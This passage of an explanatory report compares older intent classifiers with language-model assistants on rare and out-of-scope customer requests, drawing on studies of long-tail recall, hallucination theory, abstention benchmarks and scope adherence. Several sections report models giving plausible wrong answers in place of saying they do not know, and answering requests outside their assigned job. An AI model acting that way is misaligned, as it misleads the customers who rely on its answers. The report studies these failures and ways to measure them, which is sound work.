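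On known types, the language models were right for 92.9% of messages and the classifiers for 86.3%. On hidden types, where the correct answer was "unknown", the language models were right for only 42.0% and the classifiers for 38.0%. The two groups often missed different messages. Both were wrong on 39.4% of the hidden-type messages, so at least one group was right on the other 60.6%. A system that rejected a message whenever either group did would catch more unknown requests, but it would also turn away more valid ones.

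The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Grote and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a message was an outlier, the models caught more unknown requests but also rejected more known ones. When the prompt listed "unknown" as one of the possible answers, alongside the request types, the models rejected fewer messages, and a larger share of those rejections were correct. A builder can therefore shift the balance between silent and visible failures by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, much as builders of older bots could by moving the threshold.

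Language models are sometimes clearly worse at rejecting out-of-scope requests. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) tested models on conversations between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot. Llama-3 70B, a mid-sized open model, identified 87% of in-scope requests correctly, compared with 50% for a BERT classifier that had seen ten examples of each type. But its F1 score on out-of-scope messages was only 6, compared with 41 for BERT. DeepSeek-R1 70B, another open model, scored 36. The dataset has only 29 conversations, but the same pattern appeared in a much larger collection of television dialogue.

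Small models can also get ordinary requests wrong. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the gaming company's messages, the best model got 53.7% right. On a set of voice commands, the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 was to treat a request to play music as a question about music. Requests to play music are common, and some voice assistants rebuilt on language models have also got worse at common commands.

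The newest test is in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026), which evaluated "typed decision models". These models take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each. One of them, Jev, scored 86.0 in macro-F1 without any training examples on a version of CLINC150 that includes unfamiliar messages. An earlier method trained on the dataset's labels had scored 95.7. Across 38 test sets where the earlier method had learned from such labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4.

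The most common reason Jev fell short was that the annotators had followed a convention that the label's name did not reveal. Training on labelled examples largely fixed this. Šuppa and Kopčan fine-tuned an open language model on 500 examples, plus a separate set for checking progress, and it closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev and the specialised methods. So language models can learn a company's own categories very well, but somebody still has to supply examples, which are scarcest for rare requests.

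### Sending only the doubtful messages to a language model

A company can also keep its classifier and add a language model for difficult messages. Arora and colleagues ran a SetFit classifier several times on each message with random parts of the network switched off, and sent the message to a language model when the answers disagreed. On the datasets where the test messages resembled the training data, the combination came within about two points of the language model's F1 score and took roughly half as long.

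Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built a similar hybrid around a classifier that the Swiss company Telepathy Labs runs on tens of thousands of interactions a day. The system scores how much a new message differs from the training data. If the score is high, it passes the message to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely request types. Llama either picks one or labels the message out of scope. The researchers trained it to do this without any out-of-scope data. They gave it each training message once with the correct type among the options and once with only wrong types, where the right answer was "out of scope".

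They tested the hybrid on 6,492 real messages to the company's system. Without fine-tuning, the overall F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as the language model received more of the messages. After fine-tuning, the score stayed at about 0.85 however many messages the model received. When it received every message, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%, while precision stayed at about 51%. The system therefore still accepted three in ten out-of-scope messages, and about half the messages it rejected were in scope.

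This kind of router can't correct the classifier's confident errors, because the language model never sees those messages. On the supplement seller's data, Zaera and colleagues found that 40% to 88% of the classifier's in-scope mistakes went to the language model, depending on the threshold. The rest went to the customer. Routing can also worsen out-of-scope detection if the language model rarely rejects anything. On Castillo-López and colleagues' hospital data, BERT's out-of-scope F1 score fell from 41 to zero when Llama-3 handled the messages BERT was uncertain about.

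### A label is not a reply

In all these experiments, the system chooses from a list, which is a much narrower job than writing a reply. A customer who asks a classifier-based bot about deliveries during a lockdown and gets a postcode check can probably tell that the bot has misunderstood. A language model that writes its own reply can address the lockdown directly and still be wrong about whether the company delivers. That error is harder for the customer to notice, and tests that only check the chosen label can't detect it.

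A model that recognises an out-of-scope message when "out of scope" is on the list may still answer it in conversation, where models often respond to requests outside their assigned purpose. Sometimes that helps the customer. In CLINC150, the correct response to the question about sports teams is to reject it, but an assistant with a search tool could look up the scores.

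## Which kinds of rare request does pretraining reach, and which does it not?

A request can be rare among one bank's customers but common in writing, so whether pretraining helps depends on what exactly is rare. Here are four versions of the request about the dead father's allotment:

| What is rare | Example | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a common request | "Can you shove my allotment money back to the 5th?" | In the bank's ordinary script for changing a payment date |
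| The request, but not its logic | "My father died. Can his allotment payment come out of my account instead?" | In many guides to settling an estate |
| A public fact | "Will the council let me take over his plot?" | Perhaps on one page of the council's website |
| A rule, record or exception inside one company | "Will you keep paying the rent from his account until the estate is settled?" | In the bank's procedures and its records of the account |

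One conversation may contain all four, so an assistant can understand the customer's odd phrasing perfectly and still get the bank's rule wrong.

### Unusual wording

Pretraining text contains slang, misspellings and many ways of asking for the same thing, so a language model has probably seen something like "shove my money back to the 5th". Fine-tuned classifiers have less text to draw on, and RoBERTa lost almost nine points of accuracy on the most unusual messages in CLINC150.

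Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's text and one more natural. Wording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons. However, both wordings were in clear English, and many customers' messages are not.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching phrases from medical notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. The models were about as likely to invent a code for a misspelling, a one-off abbreviation or a rare wording as for a frequent phrase. Models can also pick a real code that is wrong, but for unusual wording, the claim that they remove the difference between common and rare requests seems largely right.

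### An uncommon request with familiar logic

The request about the father's payment combines ideas that people often write about separately, even if they rarely write about all of them together with an allotment.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from facts that a model has to store individually. Developers keep fitting more of the skills into smaller models, but a model cannot deduce a fact such as the year a particular student contest began.

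*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) supports this distinction. When models were given the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, they were more accurate on rarely mentioned facts than on common ones. People showed the same pattern, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler. The models could therefore find rare facts in a text they were given, but had trouble recalling them from memory.

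Those questions were about single facts, not a plan involving a death and a payment, so the evidence that language models handle unusual combinations as well as common ones is indirect. The claim is still plausible wherever the logic is familiar.

### Rare public facts

Pretraining text also has a long tail. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranked film titles by their number of votes on IMDb and split them into three groups, each with a third of the votes. The most popular group had 767 titles, and the least popular had more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the total. Similarly, *LMEnt* (2025) found that 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities fall outside the most frequently mentioned group. A council's rule on inheriting an allotment is probably far into this tail.

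For each question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

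They then tested whether the documents caused the difference by training a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. They estimated from the trend across model sizes that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

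Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which doesn't require access to the training data. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a film or where somebody was born. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. A much weaker model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those correctly, so larger models had mainly improved on popular subjects. The exception was questions about which country something was in, where accuracy was high regardless of popularity, probably because names often contain clues.

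Using about 18,000 questions on films, books, academics and general subjects, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 was also less accurate about less popular entities. It answered 40.3% of questions correctly for the most popular entities, 33.4% for the middle group and 19.0% for the least popular.

Newer models do much better. Calderon and colleagues first tested whether a model had stored a fact, by giving it the Wikipedia passage that led up to the fact and asking it to supply the missing part. For the least-viewed fifth of pages, Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts, against 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth. But without that passage it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the common ones. "Thinking", in which the model produces intermediate text before it answers, raised both figures:

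| | Common facts | Rare facts | Gap | Failure rate on rare facts ÷ failure rate on common ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from Sun and colleagues | 40.3% | 19.0% | 21.3 points | 1.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, direct answers | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points | 4.0 |

The rows are only a rough guide to change over time, because the two studies used different questions and different definitions of rare, and the Gemini figures cover only facts the model had stored. Within the Gemini results, thinking cut failures on rare facts by more than half, from 36.7% to 16.6%. It cut failures on common facts by an even larger proportion, so the gap in percentage points narrowed while the ratio of failure rates rose. The invented bank's new bot had the same pattern.

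Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a formula that would produce it. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and scored how accurate the references were. If *q* is the score from 0 to 1, *P* the number of parameters and *S* the number of publications on the topic, then

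$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma$$

The letters α, β and γ stand for constants fitted to the data. The curve is S-shaped, and its slope from rare to common topics is

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial \log_{10} S} = \beta\,q(1-q)$$

The slope is steepest at a score of 0.5. At 0.9 it is only 36% as steep, because there is little room left to improve. But rearranging the formula gives

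$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma$$

A larger model adds the same amount to the left-hand side for every topic, so the gap between common and rare topics stays the same on this scale. If the formula is right, larger models raise the whole curve, and it looks flatter only where common topics approach a perfect score. The formula is a rough description, as it explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families.

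Most other recent tests also find that models are less accurate about obscure subjects than popular ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which checked longer pieces of writing, GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), training six small models to be more factual raised their accuracy on PopQA by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of questions but only 7.0 for the least popular, which widened the gap.

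In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave a smaller share of the known facts about obscure entities than about popular ones (34% against 47%), but a larger share of what it stated was correct (69% against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower on both measures for obscure entities.

Models now answer many questions about obscure facts, but they still miss most of the most obscure ones. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The best models answer almost all of the questions at the easiest two levels, and GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% at the sixth. At the seventh, where a typical task is to name a little-cited computer scientist's field and one of their works, the best models scored 22% to 28%. Li set the levels by testing which of six models could answer each question, so the low scores at the seventh level are partly a result of that method. The testing company Artificial Analysis removed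 questions that had become too easy from its own factual-recall test. The most accurate model on the new version, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

Li also found that, after accounting for model size, newer open models released between 2023 and 2026 were no better at these questions than older ones. That suggests better training methods have improved reasoning much more than recall of rare facts.

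*LLMpedia* (2026) argues that tests with fixed questions understate what models know about obscure subjects. Its researchers had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Where they could find evidence online, 57.6% of the claims were true, 0.6% were false and the rest were unverifiable. But the model supplied the subjects itself, so these results may not apply to the questions a bank's customers ask.

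Language models' accuracy on public facts, both common and rare, has improved far more than the gap between the two has narrowed. A customer with an obscure question is much better off than in 2023, but is still more likely to get a wrong answer than someone with a common question.

### Looking facts up

An assistant can also retrieve documents instead of relying on memory. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search, which raised its accuracy by about seven points overall. The improvement was largest for unpopular subjects, and a small model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it on the 4,000 least popular questions.

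That overall gain is a net figure, since retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and in only 14% of those where it did harm. Mallen and colleagues got better results by using retrieval only for less popular subjects. A newer model may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page, but it still can't find the council's allotment rule on a page that doesn't contain it.

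Search based on similarity of meaning can also miss obscure entities systematically, *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports. It cites earlier tests in which such systems did much worse than keyword search on simple questions about entities, and worked well mainly for entities common in their training data. Retrieval can remove most of the penalty for rarity when it finds the right page, but that page may be harder to find for the rare requests that need it.

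### Rules and records inside one company

Pretraining can teach a model what banks usually do when a customer dies, but probably not whether a particular bank would keep paying that customer's allotment rent.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Banking, a test of this kind of knowledge. It has 97 customer-service tasks at an invented bank, whose products and rules fill 698 documents. A language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the rules, discover which tools it can use and make the right changes to the bank's database. The average task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls.

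| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No access to the documents | about 2% on average |
| All 698 documents in its context | about 12% at best |
| Search | 25.5% at best |
| Only the documents the task needed | 39.7% at best |

Two of the 97 tasks only check that the agent doesn't make up missing information, which accounts for the 2%. Pretraining alone was therefore almost useless here, even though the models had surely read a lot about banking.

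Scores have since doubled. At the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which runs a current version of the test, with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Changes to the test may explain some of the improvement. These tasks are also much harder than most customer requests, so a bank should not expect its assistant to fail half the time.

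Agents sometimes fail because they don't find the right pages. In the original test, one search tool found 57% of the necessary documents when Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the searches, but only 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them with reasoning switched off. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents also assumed this meant a credit card and never looked at the other accounts. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions like this one.

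Even with the right pages, the best model failed on 60% of tasks. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to request the increase first, but many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked. A small change to the request about the father could create a similar problem, for example if reporting his death froze the account before the rent was paid.

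Tools give the agent access to records, but the agent still has to check them. In another task, the bank's system lists a dispute as under review, but the customer then says that all the disputes have been approved. Many agents credited the money without checking. A bank's assistant would also need to check whether the father's account belongs to the estate the customer describes.

τ-Banking leaves out two problems that real companies are likely to have. The first is an exception that nobody has written down. Two reviewers confirmed that an agent could complete every task from the documents and tools provided. In a real bank, an experienced clerk might know that the bereavement team lets small payments continue for a month, and no search would find that. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the same banking test to study one possible remedy, in which agents learn from feedback after deployment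 without any retraining of the model.

The other problem is that documents can conflict. Shi and colleagues generated theirs from a single structured database, partly to avoid accidental contradictions. A real bank may have an old page that says to stop all payments when a customer dies and a new one that makes an exception for rent. A page can also conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, and Mallen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models sometimes ignored the retrieved text and relied on memory. If most banks stop rent payments when a customer dies, an assistant might say that this bank does too, even with the correct page in its context.

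For private rules and records, pretraining therefore does not remove the difference between common and rare requests, but good documentation might. A language-model assistant may need only a clear page that its search can find, instead of the sample messages and script that an older chatbot needed. A bank could write that page for a request it receives twice a year, but someone there first has to know that the rule exists.

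## When a language model does not know, does it say so?

If the bank has no page about paying rent from a dead customer's account, the best an assistant can do is say that it doesn't know and pass the customer to someone who might. Language models in 2023 rarely did this. Some of today's models do it often and so leave many questions unanswered, while others still guess at most of what they don't know.

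### The early evidence

The strongest early evidence that language models hide their failures is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2024. One of the researchers, Hernández-Orallo, called newer models "more correct, but also more incorrect". The team tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. Each family included small and large models. Some models were only pretrained, and others were also post-trained to follow instructions.

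Zhou and colleagues gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering geography questions, answering science questions, and rearranging information into a new form. They varied the difficulty and the wording, then sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In an avoidant reply, the model strayed from the question or said it didn't know.

Larger and more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly and avoided far fewer, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. According to *Nature*'s news report on the study, wrong answers made up more than 60% of all replies that were not correct for several of the models with post-training. That figure is roughly the share of failures that were silent.

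The models also avoided hard questions about as often as easy ones, whereas a bank clerk is more likely to say "let me check" when a question is hard. A customer therefore couldn't take a direct answer as a sign that the model could handle the question.

The researchers then asked people to judge whether the models' replies were correct. According to *Nature*'s report, people accepted wrong answers as right roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and difficult questions. A bank's customers might notice more errors about their own accounts, since they know what they have paid and to whom. They would probably notice fewer errors about the bank's rules, because people don't usually ask about rules they already know.

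The study is weaker evidence about the change from old chatbots to new ones. It compares language models with earlier language models, not with intent classifiers, and about 98% of RoBERTa's failures on CLINC150 were already silent. Its "avoidant" category also mixes useful warnings with irrelevant text. A model with only pretraining may respond to a question by continuing the text with something irrelevant, which a customer would notice but an operator could not count the way it counts fallbacks. Some of the avoidance that disappeared in later models was therefore never a useful warning. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and none of them could look anything up.

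### Why pretraining produces plausible errors

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech gave a mathematical reason why language models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

It begins with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains *n* statements of birthdays, and *m* of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next statement from the same source would give a birthday that the text has not yet included is approximately

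$$\hat{U} = \frac{m}{n}$$

If 2,000 of 10,000 statements are one-off mentions, Û is 20%. Intuitively, a source with many one-off facts probably has many more that the sample missed.

Now suppose a model is calibrated, which means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. About 20% of the birthdays it generates then have to be ones it has never seen, because that is how often new birthdays occur in the source. But it has no means of telling which unseen birthdays are true. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove a version of this for any learning method:

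$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \hat{U} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false possibilities outnumber true ones. The result holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

This gives a reason to expect more errors in the long tail, since facts that appear only once in the training text are rare by definition. It does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times. It also does not cover the bank's private rule about rent, which is probably not in the training text.

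In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang extended the argument to other kinds of error. They compared generating text with an apparently easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. A model that generated only valid statements could also do this second task, because anyone could check whether the model gave a statement a high probability. Errors on the second task therefore imply errors on the first. On a test where half the statements are valid, the relationship is

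$$\text{generation error} \ge 2 \times \text{classification error} - \text{small terms}$$

If the best available classifier misclassifies 10% of such statements, a model that generates them will be wrong at least about 20% of the time.

Both results allow for a chatbot that never hallucinates. The 2025 paper describes a simple one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. An old bot with strict rules comes close to this. The results apply to a model that reproduces the patterns of its training text, which seldom has "I don't know" where a birthday would go. Developers can change this in post-training, so the mathematics explains why a pretrained model generates false statements but not why the finished product still does.

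### Why tests reward a guess

Part of the explanation is how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing pays whenever there is any chance at all. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score of a guess becomes

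$$E = p - L(1-p)$$

The best choice then depends on how likely the guess is to be right:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.90 | −9.45 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −4.50 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.45 |

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each answer 60 correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. If the test counts only correct answers, the second model wins by 64 to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the second model loses by 28 to 60.

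In 2025, Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who picks the version of a model with the highest scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. The researchers proposed that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A test might, for example, tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points.

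Some testing companies have started to penalise errors. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, on accuracy in the factual-recall test AA-Omniscience and another 5% on avoiding hallucinations in that test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company also runs a test of legal work in which any serious hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. But another 10% of the index comes from a set of very hard questions on which only correct answers count, so models can still raise their scores by guessing.

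### What current models do

AA-Omniscience is the most direct current test of whether models decline to answer when they do not know. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Models work from memory, without tools. Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

The "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes is the share of replies that were wrong among all those that were not correct. If *A* is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly and *H* is its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions is

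$$W = H(100 - A)$$

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. It gives wrong answers to about 70% of the remaining questions, or about 22 of every 100 asked. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an accuracy of about 48% and the lowest rate of wrong answers on the remaining questions, 4%, which is about two of every 100 asked.

A third model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has the best net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%:

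| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

(Rounding makes Carbon's row add up to 101.)

Argon makes few errors, but it leaves about half the questions without a full answer, presumably including some it would have got right if it had tried. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Compared with Argon, Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones, so their net scores are nearly the same. A company that looked at only one measure would choose Fable 5.1 if that measure was accuracy and Argon if it was the hallucination rate.

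The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, Argon, Carbon and Fable 5.1 score about 48 − 2*L*, 59 − 5*L* and 68 − 22*L*, respectively. As before, *L* is the harm from a silent failure divided by the harm from a visible one, minus one. Fable 5.1 scores highest if a silent failure does less than about one and a half times as much harm as a visible one. Carbon scores highest from there up to roughly five times, and Argon above that. The five-times threshold is very rough because it depends on a difference of two or three wrong answers.

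These rates may well not carry over to a bank's customers. When AA-Omniscience first came out in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus did best on law, for example, and GPT-5.1 on business. If the rates did carry over, Fable 5.1 might be the right choice for questions about branch opening hours and Argon for questions about who may move a dead customer's money.

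Like the silent share, the hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Fable 5.1 now leaves ten questions per 100 unanswered or only partly answered. If it learned the answer to one of them, its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, even with no more wrong answers. Under the Intelligence Index's weights, the higher rate would lower the model's score very slightly more than the extra correct answer would raise it.

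### Can a model abstain more without knowing less?

Models have improved considerably since the test began. In November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, and the best net scores were barely above zero. Carbon now scores 54 on version 1.1, which is not directly comparable with the original. Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the best score has probably improved by more than the difference between these figures.

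One of the largest changes came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% on the original test, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, leaving fewer questions to get wrong, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than 44%. The model is still far from reliable, because when it doesn't give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about half the time.

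Anthropic's models moved the other way that month. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 against Claude Fable 5, also on the original test:

| Per 100 questions | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more correct answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 more wrong ones, as if it had attempted a few more questions and got half of them right. The two models therefore score the same if each wrong answer loses one point, but Fable 5.1 would score 16 points lower if each lost ten. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and declined to answer the rest.

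Companies also publish hallucination rates that measure something different. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The figure for Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. These are presumably shares of everything the models produced, not of the questions they failed on, which would explain why they are so far below 51% and 92%. Astra hallucinates much less than Sol in both sets of figures. But a bank that took OpenAI's 2% as the share of its assistant's failures that are silent could underestimate that share by a factor of 25.

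Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that bigger models with more training avoided fewer questions. In these results, Fable 5.1 fits that pattern, but Argon, Carbon and Astra do not. Size was already an unreliable predictor of net score in 2025, when Jackson and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored better than larger models from the Kimi K2 family because it gave fewer wrong answers.

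### Requests outside the assistant's job

A customer-service assistant also has to turn away some questions it could answer. A bank might want its assistant to discuss accounts and payments but not inheritance tax, where a plausible-sounding mistake could be expensive. *OffTopicEval*, which Jingdi Lei, Varun Gumma and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether models keep to such a narrow purpose.

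The researchers gave 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) instructions for a particular job, then sent them requests that belonged to it and requests that did not. Some of the out-of-scope requests were obviously off topic. In others, the researchers had reworded the request to look like part of the job. If *a* is the share of in-scope requests that a model accepts and *r* the share of out-of-scope requests that it declines, its score is

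$$\frac{2ar}{a+r}$$

This average is low whenever either share is low, so a model can't do well by accepting everything or refusing everything.

A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored highest, at 80%. The largest Qwen-3 model scored 78%, OpenAI's models between 62% and 73%, Google's Gemma 40% and Meta's Llama-3 24%. A model that accepted 99% of in-scope requests would score 80% if it declined about 67% of out-of-scope ones, and 24% if it declined about 14%.

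Lei and colleagues also tried two remedies that change only the prompt. The first has the model reduce the user's request to its simplest form before responding, which removes some of the disguise. It improved results by up to 23%. The second has the model return to its original instructions before responding, which improved results by 41% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 and 27% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3. A builder can add either remedy in a sentence or two, so a deployed assistant may behave much better or worse than one would expect from its underlying model's raw scores.

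The benchmark counts any answer to an off-topic request as a failure, whether the answer is correct or false. It therefore measures whether models stay within their instructions, and only indirectly how often they mislead people. But a model that rarely recognises when a request is outside its job is unlikely to hand over borderline requests, such as one about a dead father's allotment.

### Is confident error built in?

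Pretraining leaves every language model with gaps in its knowledge and the ability to fill them with plausible guesses. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to about 70% among leading models, whereas models with similar pretraining should guess about equally often if pretraining alone caused confident errors. The gap between Sol and Astra is also too large for four extra points of knowledge to explain. Developers' choices after pretraining therefore seem to matter a great deal, but developers do not publish enough about their training to show which choices matter.

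There is also evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai and his co-authors cite, compares the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer closely matched how often answers with that probability were right. Afterwards the match was much poorer. The pretrained model contained useful information about its own uncertainty, and post-training damaged some of it.

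The company that deploys the model can also make it decline to answer more often, though it will then withhold some correct answers. But a company that judges its assistant by how few conversations reach its staff has little reason to do this, just as businesses with older bots had little reason to raise the threshold.

Some confident errors would remain despite all this, because a model can abstain only when something in its calculations marks an answer as doubtful. If this bank's rule on rent payments differs from the usual one, a model may state the usual rule with a confidence that would be justified for banks in general. Training it to abstain when unsure would not help. It would have to look up the answer to any question about this bank's rules, however familiar the question seemed.

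### From recall tests to customer requests

Each question on AA-Omniscience has one short answer, and the model has to know it or decline to answer. A bank's assistant can usually search documents, and it can ask customers what they mean. The bank therefore can't use a model's hallucination rate on the test to predict how many customers will get a wrong answer.

Errors are much less frequent in everyday use with a search tool. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers four older models:

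| | Claims that were false | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, GPT-5's hallucination rate was above 75%, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. AA-Omniscience uses deliberately hard questions, the model has no search tool, and the rate is calculated only from replies that were not correct. OpenAI counted errors across all kinds of ordinary conversation.

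The thinking version of GPT-5 made far fewer false claims per response than o3 and only slightly fewer correct ones, so most of its improvement did not come from saying less. Compared with GPT-4o, the main version had a smaller drop in false claims and also made fewer correct ones. But these are averages over ChatGPT users' requests, most of which were probably common questions. A model could make few false claims on average and still be wrong about most rare requests.

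Recall still matters when a model can search, because the model needs it to choose search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't recall this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't recall that an executor settles a dead customer's affairs might search the bank's documents for the wrong words. It would then have to recognise that the pages did not answer the question, which is a different skill from recognising that it can't recall a fact.

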